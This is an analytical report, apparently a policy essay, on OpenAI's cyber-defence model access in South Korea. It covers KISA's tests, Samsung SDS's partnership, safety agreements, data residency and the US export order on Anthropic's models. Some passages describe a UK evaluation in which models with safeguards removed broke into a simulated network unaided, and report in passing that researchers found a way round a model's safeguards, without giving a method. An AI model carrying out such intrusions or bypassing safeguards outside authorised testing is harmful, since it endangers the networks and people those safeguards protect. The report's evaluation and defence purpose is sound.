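KISA began testing GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026, and in September OpenAI announced access for a first group of Korean companies, starting with Samsung SDS. Neither KISA nor the companies appear to have published results by early December, so it is too early to say whether OpenAI's models have made any Korean organisation safer. It is fairly clear, though, what KISA or Samsung SDS would have to publish to show this.

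### KISA's tests

Access for government staff was nearly final when Kwon spoke on 27 May. Edaily's *KISA, GPT-5.5 사이버 테스트* (2026) reports that KISA had access and had started work by 12 June, about two weeks after the ministry formalised its part in GTAC. KISA received GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive of OpenAI's two offers at the time, so it could also simulate attacks in a controlled setting.

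KISA wanted to find out whether the model could be used in practice to identify and respond to security threats, DigitalToday reported. It planned to use the results to advise the Korean IT industry on AI-based attacks. If the model worked, KISA planned to use it to check software, including open-source code, and inspect important infrastructure. It might also run a separate pilot scheme and red-team tests, in which security staff play the attacker. An official said KISA was testing how far it could use the model "within the role assigned to KISA".

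This is a sensible but loosely defined first step. DigitalToday's account includes no list of systems, end date or standard for deciding whether the model works. Without such a standard, KISA could call the test a success after finding a handful of flaws, which almost any capable tool could find on a neglected system.

OpenAI's terms may also restrict what KISA can do next. KISA might need OpenAI to approve checking open-source code for Korean companies as a government mission, and it could not simply lend the model to a company. DigitalToday noted that similar bodies in Britain and the United States had mostly kept to evaluating models and publishing guidelines. KISA would be trying something fairly new if it took the model into industry.

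Before KISA had GPT-5.5-Cyber, it worked with a Korean company on a simulated attack using Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and found seven vulnerabilities. The ministry then called an urgent meeting of security chiefs from major companies and distributed guidelines for chief executives. DigitalToday does not report how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether the company repaired them.

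KISA also expected to get Claude Mythos Preview. On 3 June, after earlier attempts had failed, the ministry confirmed that it would take part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On 12 June it was still waiting for Anthropic's response on security requirements. KISA would learn more by running both companies' models on the same systems than by testing either one alone.

In November the ministry sent the National Assembly a document on hacking trends and the government's response, a natural place to mention findings from KISA's tests. *사이버 침해사고 31% 급증* (Seo Hyo-bin, 서효빈, 2026) describes the document's plans for AI-based defence in some detail but mentions no test results. KISA may be keeping results private, with good reason if they describe unrepaired flaws. It may also have moved to a newer model. In September Kim Kyoung-hoon, the head of OpenAI's Korean office, said the company was trying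 to give the Korean government fast access to its most advanced models.

### The expansion to companies

At a press conference on 9 September for the first anniversary of the Korean office, Kim announced that OpenAI would extend Daybreak Blue and Red, with models including GPT-5.6-Cyber, from the government and KISA to private companies. Park Jong-jin (박종진, 2026), in *오픈AI, 사이버 보안 접근권 '데이브레이크' 韓 기업 5개사 확대*, gives the number of companies as five in the headline but quotes Kim as saying five or more. Samsung SDS is the only one that can be named with confidence.

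TAC had been running in Korea since April, so these were not the first private users there. The September step looks more like a formal partnership for selected companies. The level of access matters because Blue does not include GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI does not appear to have said which level each company will get.

Kim also told reporters that Samsung SDS and other Samsung companies would use the cyber models first because security work in the private sector takes considerable expertise, Ahn reported. More companies would follow if that stage went well. Kim gave no date for the next stage and did not explain how OpenAI would judge the first stage.

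It is unclear how this fits with five or more partners. The five may include several Samsung companies, or OpenAI may have chosen five unrelated companies and started with Samsung. If all five belong to one group, the expansion is much narrower than the headline suggests.

Samsung SDS had announced its own part a day earlier, at its annual conference in Seoul. It said it would be the first South Korean pilot partner in OpenAI's Daybreak Partner Program, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung SDS to expand partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic to drive AI transformation* (2026). Until then, its work with OpenAI had mainly been advising companies on adopting ChatGPT Enterprise. Choi Hyo-kyung (최효경, 2026), in *삼성SDS, 오픈AI·앤트로픽과 '기업 AX 동맹'*, lists the security tasks that Daybreak supports:

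1. finding possible flaws
2. checking whether each flaw could do real damage
3. ranking the flaws by risk
4. writing and testing patches
5. confirming that the final fix works

Samsung SDS plans to send security specialists to its customers, along with engineers who adapt the software on site. These staff may be as useful as the models, because many companies have nobody who can judge an AI-written report of a flaw, let alone install a patch without breaking something else.

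Samsung SDS calls its general approach to AI "client zero", meaning that it tries a tool in its own operations before selling it. This is prudent for security tools, because early mistakes will happen on its own systems. But the first evidence of how well the tools work will probably come from a company that sells the service. KISA or an independent customer would be a better judge. Samsung SDS also formed a strategic partnership with Anthropic in July, so it is at least not tied to one supplier and could compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's.

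Samsung SDS could become the kind of intermediary for small organisations that OpenAI wanted in its American plan, but press accounts of its conference mention no prices and no scheme for small customers. For now, the companies that already have the most security staff are getting access first.

The government's programme continues separately. Kim said governments and companies use the models for different purposes. He also said OpenAI was working with several agencies besides KISA, but did not name them.

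### The agreement with the AI Safety Institute

OpenAI signed an MoU with Korea's AI Safety Institute on 17 June. About three weeks earlier, the ministry had said that the company would review a request for such cooperation.

The institute and OpenAI agreed to share methods and benchmarks for testing AI in high-risk fields, according to Park Jong-jin (박종진, 2026) in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화*. They will exchange technical information for tests suited to the Korean language and society, and work towards an evaluation system that other countries could also use. The MoU formally extends the one OpenAI signed with the ministry in October 2025.

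Korean tests are useful because a model may behave differently in different languages. A safeguard that catches a dangerous request in English may miss it in Korean. A translated benchmark would also leave out local risks, such as a message that imitates a Korean bank or government website well enough to fool a Korean reader.

The ministry's description of the MoU, as IANS relays it, covers evaluation and does not include access to cyber models. English-language coverage can obscure this. The headline of IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) makes the agreement sound like part of the cyber plan. Korean has separate words for safety and security, and Park's headline presents the MoU as an addition to OpenAI's security work. Some reports also count Korea as one of four countries in GTAC, which is a different group from the four with safety agreements.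 Institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan signed those agreements with OpenAI before Korea's did, while GTAC includes Canada and not Britain.

Park expects the MoU to help with a practical problem in the AI Basic Act. The Act gives some developers extra duties if they used more than 10^26 calculations in total to train a model. With 10,000 processors that each perform 10^15 calculations a second, reaching that number would take

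10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

An outsider cannot easily check how long a company trained a model or how many processors it used, so the government needs developers' cooperation. No model was subject to these duties in June, but verification will become more pressing as training runs get larger.

The two sides had yet to work out most of the cooperation when they signed. IANS reported that they planned a working-level meeting to settle the details. No joint evaluation appears to have come out since.

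### Evaluating a model and using it for defence

A British test from December shows how the institute's work differs from KISA's. The UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre built a simulated network for a fictional company that does classified research, and let OpenAI's models try to break in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Jeong Seung-pil (정승필, 2026), in *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다*. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and using the model cost about $50. It also found routes into the network that the researchers had not planned. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed to break in.

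The researchers had removed the models' safeguards, and no security staff were monitoring or defending the network. Jeong notes that the test did not establish whether the AI could escape detection or cause damage on a real network. These choices are reasonable for an evaluation, because the researchers wanted to know how much the models could do, and safeguards would have hidden some of their abilities. The researchers had also built the network themselves, so they could tell exactly when a model had succeeded.

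A security team at a ministry or a power company does not know how many flaws its systems contain, and it has to keep them running while it looks. It gains nothing until someone fixes the flaws the model finds. A model with excellent test results may therefore do little for an organisation that is slow to install patches, while a weaker one could help a lot where nobody has checked the software for years.

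The British result gives KISA a strong reason to test newer models than the one it began with, and to assume that attackers will eventually have something similar. If the Korean institute ran comparable tests, it could tell KISA which models are worth trying, but only KISA and the organisations it works with could find out whether those models improve security in practice.

### What would show that access helps

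Five measures would go a long way towards an answer. For Korea, almost nothing is public on any of them.

| Measure | Definition | Reported for Korea by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws | Flaws that the system's owner or an independent tester has reproduced | None found with OpenAI's models; KISA found seven vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 |
| False alarms | Share of checked findings that prove wrong or harmless | Nothing |
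| Time to patch | Days from discovery until the fix is running on the live system | Nothing |
| Share fixed | Share of confirmed flaws that the owner repairs within a set time, such as 90 days | Nothing |
| Incidents avoided | Break-ins expected without the model, minus those that happened | Only national totals of incidents |

OpenAI's model is most useful when it finds confirmed flaws that existing tools and human testers had missed. If a ministry's ordinary scanner would have found the same flaws, the model has added little except perhaps speed. KISA could check this by running the scanner and the model on the same systems.

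False alarms take up the time of staff who already have too little. Suppose a model reports 200 problems, only 50 are real, and each report takes three hours to check. Staff would spend 450 hours on the 150 false ones, or about 11 weeks of one person's work, before repairing anything. A model that finds fewer problems but makes fewer mistakes might well be more useful.

Time to patch should be measured up to when the fix is running on the live system, not when the model has written it. SK Telecom, for example, had neglected updates that already existed before its breach. A model that writes a fix in minutes can still make little difference if the organisation takes months to test and install it.

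KISA could publish totals for all of this without helping attackers, because a count or an average delay does not reveal where a flaw is. The government already plans a scheme that would let ethical hackers look for flaws and report them all year round, with publication once the organisation has dealt with them, Seo reported. The same rule would suit flaws found by AI.

### Discovered flaws and repaired ones

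A large number of discovered flaws makes good publicity but is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is. If a developer's AI found 5,000 flaws in other people's software and the maintainers repaired 200, the developer could advertise 5,000 discoveries even though 96% of the flaws remained.

A low share of repairs can also mislead, because the flaws may have been discovered recently. If a project receives 100 reports a month and repairs every flaw exactly four months later, then after five months it will have received 500 reports and repaired 100. The share fixed will be 20%, although the maintainers are on course to fix everything. It would be fairer to count how many of the flaws reported in a given month the maintainers had repaired 90 days later.

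The people who find flaws are also often not the people who repair them. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and neither OpenAI nor KISA can make them work faster. In OpenAI's own open-source work, maintainers had accepted only about one patch for every four possible problems, even though OpenAI and its partners wrote the patches.

KISA would depend on the same maintainers if it used the models on open-source code. The government has much more control over its own systems, so the share of flaws fixed there should be far higher. Samsung SDS could report figures for the whole process, because Daybreak's listed tasks run from discovering a flaw to checking the repair.

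### Incidents avoided

The plan ultimately aims to reduce break-ins, but this is the hardest benefit to demonstrate. Korean organisations had 2,587 cyber incidents from January to October 2026, according to the ministry's document, up 31.4% from 1,969 in the same months of 2025. Monthly incidents rose from 328 in September to 429 in October.

Incidents rose 19.5% year on year in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the first-half count from the ten-month total leaves 1,351 incidents for July to October, about 44% more than in the same months of 2025. The increase therefore accelerated after KISA began its tests.

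The national total is poor evidence against the tests, and a fall would have been equally poor evidence in OpenAI's favour, because very few Korean organisations had the models and attackers were using AI too. The ministry believes that AI has cut the time and money an attacker needs to look for flaws, and it suspects that a hacker who attacked 16 financial companies used AI tools to automate the attacks.

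A simple count also gives every incident equal weight. In one, hackers took source code and user data from the streaming service TVING, exposing about 39.5 million accounts. Preventing that break-in would have done more good than preventing many minor ones.

Five companies are far too few to settle the matter. Suppose that each would have a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year without OpenAI's models. The chance that all five would get through the year safely is

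0.95^5 ≈ 77%.

A year without a breach is therefore the most likely outcome even if the models have no effect. One would expect five breaches among 100 companies, and a drop to two or three could easily be luck.

Samsung SDS and OpenAI would learn much more in the first year from time to patch, because a single large company may repair hundreds of flaws in that time. The gradual expansion also allows a fair comparison, since companies still waiting for access could record how long their repairs take now and measure again once they have the models.

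## Other agreements and the use of OpenAI's products in Korea

OpenAI's cyber models have reached only a handful of Korean companies, but its ordinary products have spread much faster. OpenAI reported that the number of people using the business version of ChatGPT in Korea grew about 28-fold in the year to August 2026. It has not published the number of users, and there is little evidence yet that they get more work done. The agreements OpenAI signed with K-water and KOTEC on 26 May do not appear to have led to a pilot, contract or result by early December.

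### K-water

K-water, the state water company, agreed to work with OpenAI to expand the use of AI in water management, adapt generative AI to K-water's needs, research water disasters, and sell the resulting technology in Korea and abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Water Resources Corporation and OpenAI Join Forces*. These commitments are loose. For disaster response, Financial News reported only that the two would "review" developing an intelligent system, so they had not yet decided to build one.

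On 24 October 2025, the day after OpenAI published its economic blueprint, K-water announced that it and OpenAI would develop language models for the water sector, tools for forecasting climate risks and a framework for plants that run themselves, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* describes this more cautiously as an agreement to explore developing a model. Seven months later, K-water and OpenAI signed another statement of intent.

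K-water hopes to export its technology through OpenAI's partnerships with other governments. It cites a forecast that the world market for AI in water management will reach $64 billion by 2029. In Korea, it plans to use its own foundation model (a general model that it can adapt to many tasks) to keep control of its data. This resembles the blueprint's dual-track strategy, although K-water seems to value OpenAI's foreign contacts at least as much as OpenAI's models.

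K-water has since made progress abroad, apparently without OpenAI. In October 2026 it signed a contract to supply its AI system for running water treatment plants to an operator in Hanoi, its second such export to Vietnam (주문정, *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출*, 2026). A new president, Yang Seung-jo, took over on 13 November and wants to export more of these systems (이준희, *양승조 체제 한국수자원공사, 반도체 메가프로젝트 용수 '기업 시간표'에 맞춘다*, 2026). Ten days later K-water signed an MoU with the telecoms company KT on using "physical AI", meaning AI that operates equipment, for water management (Edaily, *KT, 수자원공사와 '물관리 피지컬 AI' 구축 맞손*, 2026). The OpenAI agreement may still produce results, but K-water has other partners and the president who signed it has left.

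K-water already uses digital twins, which are computer models of real water systems, and these are better suited than a language model to predicting how high a river will rise. OpenAI's models could help staff search past incident reports, compare forecasts or draft warnings. K-water could test this fairly cheaply by replaying past floods and checking whether staff with the model reached good decisions sooner.

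### KOTEC

KOTEC, the state technology guarantee fund, assesses companies' technology and guarantees bank loans for those with good prospects but little collateral. Its MoU with OpenAI covers support for Korean AI start-ups and the development of an AI-based assessment system, Financial News reported. Reports of the signing mention no budget, number of start-ups or date for the system.

KOTEC's agreement comes closer than K-water's to the blueprint's advice on helping small firms adopt AI. An assessment system could read patents, business plans and accounts much faster than a person. But KOTEC loses money when a company it has guaranteed fails to repay, so it would need to know whether the system's judgements were any good. It could give the system old applications without revealing what happened to the companies, then compare the system's predictions with those of its own assessors. It should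 also check that the system does not favour start-ups that build their products on OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI's growth figures count

OpenAI's growth figures for Korea cover different products and periods. The May figures come from Jason Kwon's press conference, and those for August and September come from Kim Kyoung-hoon's. The Enterprise figure is for ChatGPT Enterprise, which adds security and management features for companies. ChatGPT Work is an agent that uses a customer's apps and files to do research, analysis and paperwork.

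| What OpenAI counted in Korea | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of Codex | 10-fold | Start of 2026 to May |
| Daily interactions with Codex | More than 30-fold | February to May 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise users | About 28-fold | Year to late August 2026 |
| Weekly users of standard ChatGPT | 35% | Year to late August 2026 |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex | About 14-fold | 1 March to early September 2026 |

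A weekly user is normally someone who used a product at least once in a given week. Press reports do not specify whether the Enterprise figure counts weekly users or everyone with an account.

None of these multiples comes with a starting number. A 28-fold rise in ChatGPT Enterprise users from August 2025 would bring the total to 28,000 if there were 1,000 users that month, or 560,000 if there were 20,000. Slower growth from a larger base can add far more people. A 35% rise from 10 million users, for example, would add 3.5 million.

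The starting number for Enterprise was probably low. OpenAI opened its Seoul office in September 2025, just after the period began. Before that, companies that wanted the product had to contact OpenAI's American headquarters, as Kim explained in Ahn's *오픈AI코리아 총괄 "韓 기업용 챗GPT 이용자 1년 새 28배 늘어"* (2026).

Samsung Electronics may also account for much of the rise. In June, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex to the company's employees, according to *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer* (Lee, 2026). Kim called this one of the largest deployments in the world. As a hypothetical example, if Korea had gone from 5,000 Enterprise users to 140,000 in a year, and 100,000 of them worked for Samsung, the rise would have been eightfold without Samsung, instead of 28-fold. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts Samsung's employees in other countries as Korean users.

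OpenAI's figures on how Koreans use its products are more informative. Financial News reported in May that more than half of Korean requests to Codex were for work other than software development, such as writing documents, analysis and research. Kwon put the share at 50%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Either figure suggests that people outside engineering departments are using the coding tool. In September Kim said that use was growing fastest among legal staff, though they may have started from a very small number.

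Work and Codex accounted for 64% of the output tokens that Korean users generated across ChatGPT's products in August, despite having fewer users than the standard chatbot, The Korea Times reported. Token counts don't measure useful work, because an agent that writes a long program and rewrites it twice produces many more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question correctly in one line.

### Use and productivity

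OpenAI's user count would be the same whether or not a company gets more work done with the time an AI agent saves. Suppose an accounts department spends 500 hours a month on 100 reports, or five hours each. With an AI agent, drafting and checking a report takes four hours, so the same reports take 400 hours. If staff have nothing else to do, the company still pays for 500 hours and gets 100 reports. If they use the spare 100 hours to write 25 more reports, output rises by 25%.

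The first case seems common, since the Bank of Korea found no link between the time workers saved and the extra work they completed. Its data came from 2025, before most of the growth OpenAI reports. Newer agents can complete much longer tasks, but companies still have to find a use for the time these agents save.

OpenAI's Korean examples show that people use AI tools, but they do not measure the benefits. At OpenAI's first event for Korean executives, the games company Krafton reported that 97.2% of its organisation had adopted generative AI tools by February 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Holds First Executive Event in Korea, Accelerating Enterprise AI Expansion* (2026). Krafton uses Codex to explain old code to new employees, write minutes and build internal tools. These uses are sensible, but the company did not report how much faster it produced games or how much money it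 saved. At Seoul National University, nearly 50,000 students and staff use ChatGPT and Codex, but this figure does not measure learning or research.

### Large and small firms

OpenAI did not break its growth figures down by company size. Most of the Korean customers it mentions are large, and more than 130 executives from major companies attended the May event. Its products may therefore be widening the gap between large and small firms that OpenAI wanted to narrow in its blueprint, at least for now. That would fit the older Korean data in which only larger and more mature firms gained.

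There is little independent evidence on small firms. The most relevant recent survey is KOTEC's own, *중소·벤처기업 AX혁신지수 실태분석 보고서* (2026), published in April. The fund approached 38,411 small companies and start-ups and received 437 valid replies, or 1.1%. It graded the companies on five levels of AI maturity, using 12 indicators that range from strategy to results, and compared them by age, sales and industry.

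With so few replies, the survey could easily overstate adoption. Suppose that 10% of small firms use AI and that these firms are five times as likely as the others to answer. Users would then make up

(0.10 × 5) ÷ (0.10 × 5 + 0.90) ≈ 36%

of the replies. The survey also has no large companies in it, so it cannot measure the gap between them and small ones. It would be more useful if KOTEC repeated it with the same companies and asked how their sales and working hours had changed.

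In February 2025, before Lee Jae Myung took office, the Ministry of SMEs and Startups set a demanding target, apparently to have 50% of small and medium-sized companies using AI by 2027. The source is Smart City Korea's *Announcement of 'AI Utilization and Expansion Plan through Fostering AI Startups'* (2025), whose English text seems to have swapped the two numbers. The ministry may define use more loosely than the count that put adoption at 9.6% of all companies in 2024. It could, for example, include a firm where one employee occasionally asks ChatGPT to translate an email.

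Small firms often have no one to choose and install these tools, so local resellers and consultants may matter more to them than OpenAI's sales team. In November, Megazone Cloud, a Korean cloud services company, became an official OpenAI partner. Edaily reported that the company plans to connect ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex to its AI platform and help customers from the first assessment to daily operation.

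### Where OpenAI processes Korean data

Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need to know where their data goes. In May 2025, OpenAI announced data residency for eligible business and university customers in South Korea (*Introducing data residency in Asia*), but it covers only storage. If an employee of an eligible Korean bank uploads a loan application and asks ChatGPT for a summary, data residency covers where the file is stored but not where ChatGPT processes it.

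1. OpenAI stores the application in Korea.
2. Ordinary processors extract the text, possibly in another country.
3. The model reads the text and writes a summary on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in AI, possibly in another country.
4. OpenAI stores the summary in Korea.

Inference residency would bring the third step to Korea. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, logins, the routing of requests and the second step could still take place abroad. Separate data rules apply to web searches and to outside apps that a customer connects to ChatGPT.

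At the end of August 2026, OpenAI offered inference residency in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, but not in South Korea, so Kwon had probably confused storage with processing at his May press conference. Kim's account in September matches OpenAI's help page. He said some data goes to a server that can do the computation, and that OpenAI was preparing to handle this step in Korea. Unless OpenAI made a separate arrangement for the government, Korean agencies had no guarantee that the cyber models would process their code inside the country.

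The location of the GPUs matters because Korea limits the transfer of personal data abroad. A bank that sends a loan application to a foreign GPU may be transferring personal data even if OpenAI deletes its copy immediately. Encryption protects the file in transit, but the model normally has to process readable text. With inference in Korea, a bank might not have to remove names and account numbers before staff could use ChatGPT. A ministry would have similar reasons to want local inference for confidential documents. Yoo (2026), in *OpenAI eyes South Korean 'inference residency' amid rapid ChatGPT growth*, writes that local inference could ease some of the privacy concerns behind the push for sovereign AI.

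Korean customers might not get every product, though. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI offered inference residency only for GPT-5.2, an older model, and excluded ChatGPT Work and image generation. If Korea received the same terms, a bank would have to choose between processing data locally and using the agents OpenAI is promoting most heavily there.

### Talks with Korean infrastructure companies

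Kim said in September that OpenAI was discussing local inference with several Korean infrastructure operators and that he hoped to offer it soon. Shin reported that Kim expected one of them to set aside some GPUs for OpenAI when it installed new ones. Kim did not name the companies or give a price or opening date, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a deal since. The unbuilt data centres planned with Samsung and SK might have supplied the GPUs.

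Price may limit demand for local processing. OpenAI includes data residency in its business and university plans at no extra cost, but GPUs reserved for Korean customers would be expensive if they stood idle at night. Kim expected each company to weigh its need for local processing against the cost. He intended to offer the service to any business that wanted it, not only regulated industries, which would help spread the expense.

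Plans for Korean cloud companies to sell OpenAI's models from their own data centres, as Microsoft does, are less advanced. Kim told reporters that he hoped this would happen "someday" and that OpenAI did not insist on American partners, according to Ahn. *오픈AI "K-AI 육성, 위협 아닌 기회"* (김미정, 2026) reports that some people in the industry expect Korean models to win public and corporate customers on data sovereignty, security and cost, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to be flexible. Local hosting would help OpenAI address the first two concerns, but some Korean cloud companies develop their own models and would have to sell a competitor's product alongside them.

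## Reliance on foreign AI for national security

Even if OpenAI moved all its Korean computing to Korea, an American company would still own the models and the US government could still restrict them. In June 2026, about two weeks after Kwon's press conference, the US government cut off all foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models. The Korean government then commissioned its own security model, but the developers will not finish testing it until July 2027. For now, Korea has to defend itself with foreign models it does not control or with domestic ones that are probably weaker.

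### OpenAI's advice and its later offer

In the blueprint, OpenAI advised Korea to separate the fields where it should work with foreign AI companies from "sovereign domains requiring technological independence", including national security. Seven months later, OpenAI offered the Korean government an American model for checking ministries' systems and protected infrastructure.

Cyber defence of this kind is hard to separate from national security. The science ministry listed the country's spy agency among the attendees at OpenAI's May workshop. On 29 May, the government announced a response to AI-based attacks that put the National Security Office in charge of sharing vulnerability information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*.

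OpenAI could reply that the blueprint also recommends partnerships "where cutting-edge technology is critical for breakthrough capabilities", which describes the search for software flaws rather well, but the same sentence advises against focusing partnerships on areas integral to national security. A better defence is that circumstances changed between the two documents, because Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and Korea had no comparable model. That is a good reason to revise the advice, but reports of the May press conference do not mention Kwon giving this reason or discussing the earlier advice.

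### Korea's attempts to join Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The partners used Mythos to search their own software for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Korea wanted to join the project from the start. Critics warned that countries outside it could be left fully exposed to AI-driven hacking, Asia Business Daily reported in April. Lee Juhee, a ruling-party member of the National Assembly, was more concerned about Korea's own preparations. She asked whether the country's security system would work against threats like Mythos, and called for dedicated organisations, budgets and trained staff.

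In May the science ministry negotiated with Anthropic over access to Mythos and an MoU. An official expected progress on the MoU once Anthropic opened its Korean office in June, according to DigitalToday's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos*. By the end of the month the access talks had stalled. Korea JoongAng Daily cited reports that the US government had considerable influence over who could join.

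South Korea joined an Anthropic-led security initiative a week after it joined OpenAI's government programme. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members in at least 15 countries and required each to meet its security standards. The next day, the ministry said that KISA had secured access to Mythos, Reuters reported. SK Telecom confirmed that it had joined, and Samsung Electronics and SK hynix were also members, according to Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative*.

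The claim of "secured access" was premature. DigitalToday reported that KISA was still waiting for Anthropic's approval on 12 June, the same day the US government intervened. The Korean companies had not begun to use the model actively either.

### The American order of 12 June

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use its Mythos or Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them.

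The order took effect immediately and covered Mythos 5, then the newest model in the Mythos line, and Fable 5, a related model for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Kim Minpyo (2026), who cites Reuters in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). These explanations are compatible, since a hostile intelligence service could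 also use such a method. Neither concerns Korea, but it lost access too, despite being an American ally. Korea's science ministry was still trying to establish the facts two days later, so it probably had no warning.

The US government relaxed the order in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Korea remained excluded. On 30 June the government lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

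American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Anthropic said it would work with the US government to extend access to its foreign partners, so Washington still had influence over access after the formal controls ended. Ahn reported for iNews24 that on 1 July neither the science ministry nor SK Telecom knew when Korean members could use the model. There appears to have been no announcement since, and it remains unclear whether KISA ever gained access.

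The interruption did little direct harm in Korea because nobody there depended on Mythos yet, but it changed the debate. *미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락* (Yoon Jeong-min, 윤정민, 2026) describes alarm in the Korean security industry and a push to build a domestic "AI shield". The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expected governments to tighten their control over frontier models, which he said were "almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

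The comparison is a little dramatic for an order that lasted 18 days, but the precedent matters more than the length. Washington had shown that it could take a defensive tool away from its allies overnight, for reasons outside their control.

### OpenAI's offer and Glasswing compared

At the May press conference, Kwon said OpenAI had the computing capacity to give broader access than Glasswing. DigitalToday reported that OpenAI planned to admit more countries and institutions. Kwon's comparison was a competitor's claim, made when Glasswing had only about 50 members.

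| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's TAC and GTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Known members in Korea | KISA, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom | KISA, Samsung SDS |
| Total size | About 200 organisations in June 2026 | About 2,000 organisations and workspaces in September 2026 |
| Main condition | Meeting Anthropic's security requirements | Passing identity checks and keeping to defensive work |
| Who can end access | Anthropic or the US government | OpenAI or the US government |
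| Confirmed use in Korea by early December | None | KISA's tests since June |

Kwon was right about the number of institutions, although one organisation can have several workspaces. His claim about countries had less support. OpenAI's government programme covered four countries in May, while Glasswing reached at least 15 a week later. OpenAI's private customers may well come from more countries than that, but the company has not published a list.

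For Korea, it matters more that OpenAI delivered its model promptly, while Anthropic's was still unavailable when the US order arrived. The order applied only to Anthropic, so KISA did not have to stop its tests.

That is an argument for having two suppliers, but it does not make OpenAI a safer one. OpenAI is also an American company, and the commerce department could send it the same kind of letter. Suppose that each company has a 5% chance in a given year of cutting Korea off for reasons of its own. The chance of losing both would be only

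0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

Now add a 5% chance that Washington restricts all American frontier models at once. The chance of losing both becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 5.2%,

or about 20 times as high. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the results explains why a second American supplier protects Korea well against a company's decisions and badly against the US government's.

### The domestic security model

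Bae announced the Korean alternative on 16 July, at a policy briefing chaired by President Lee. The government would train existing Korean models on security data and have a specialised model by the end of the year. In *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, Park Chan-kyong (2026) of the South China Morning Post attributes the plan to the risks that the American restrictions exposed. Four days after the briefing, Bae said he wanted to use the model in the public sector before the end of 2026 and then consider offering it to companies.

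On 3 September the ministry chose a group led by Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver, over one led by SK Telecom, as reported in The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). More than 30 companies, universities and research institutes are taking part, including several LG companies and the security firms S2W and Theori Korea.

The group plans to build one model specialising in attack and another in defence, according to Park Jin-hyung (박진형, 2026) in *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI*. Both will be based on Naver's HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE. Naver provides most of the computing power.

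| Source | Nvidia processors | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 4,000 B200 | 89% |
| LG CNS | 256 H200 | 6% |
| Korean government | 256 B200 | 6% |

Private companies supply about 94% of the processors for the government's national security project. This keeps the cost to taxpayers low, but the companies will expect a return.

The schedule has slipped from Bae's first description. Work began in September and should take ten months. Park Jin-hyung's *보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야* (2026) lists a first review in February 2027, a field trial in June and a final review in July. This puts the field trial about six months after Bae's target. Public bodies might try an early version before the end of the year, but the published schedule does not include this step.

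Data may be a bigger problem than computing. The model will need records of real attacks that Korean security companies have collected over many years, which are among their most valuable assets. Park Jin-hyung warns that the companies may hold back their best data unless the project settles who may use the finished model and how they will divide the income. Otherwise, they could be helping to train a product that replaces their own.

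The people involved also disagree about the project's purpose. Bae sees control as the main attraction, and believes that Korea's existing models, with further training on security data and examples of vulnerabilities, can already identify a wide range of flaws. Kim Seung-joo, a professor at Korea University's graduate school of information security, thinks the government must decide whether it wants to use Korean models or build a security AI comparable to the world's best. For the latter, he argues, it should not restrict developers to particular Korean models.

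Kim has identified a real conflict between building a model for everyday defence and building a reserve in case foreign access ends. A model for everyday defence has to be as good as possible, whoever made its foundations. A reserve can be somewhat worse, but it must not rely on anything a foreign government can withdraw. The government has described the project mostly in terms of dependence, so it seems better described as a reserve, which is also the more achievable goal.

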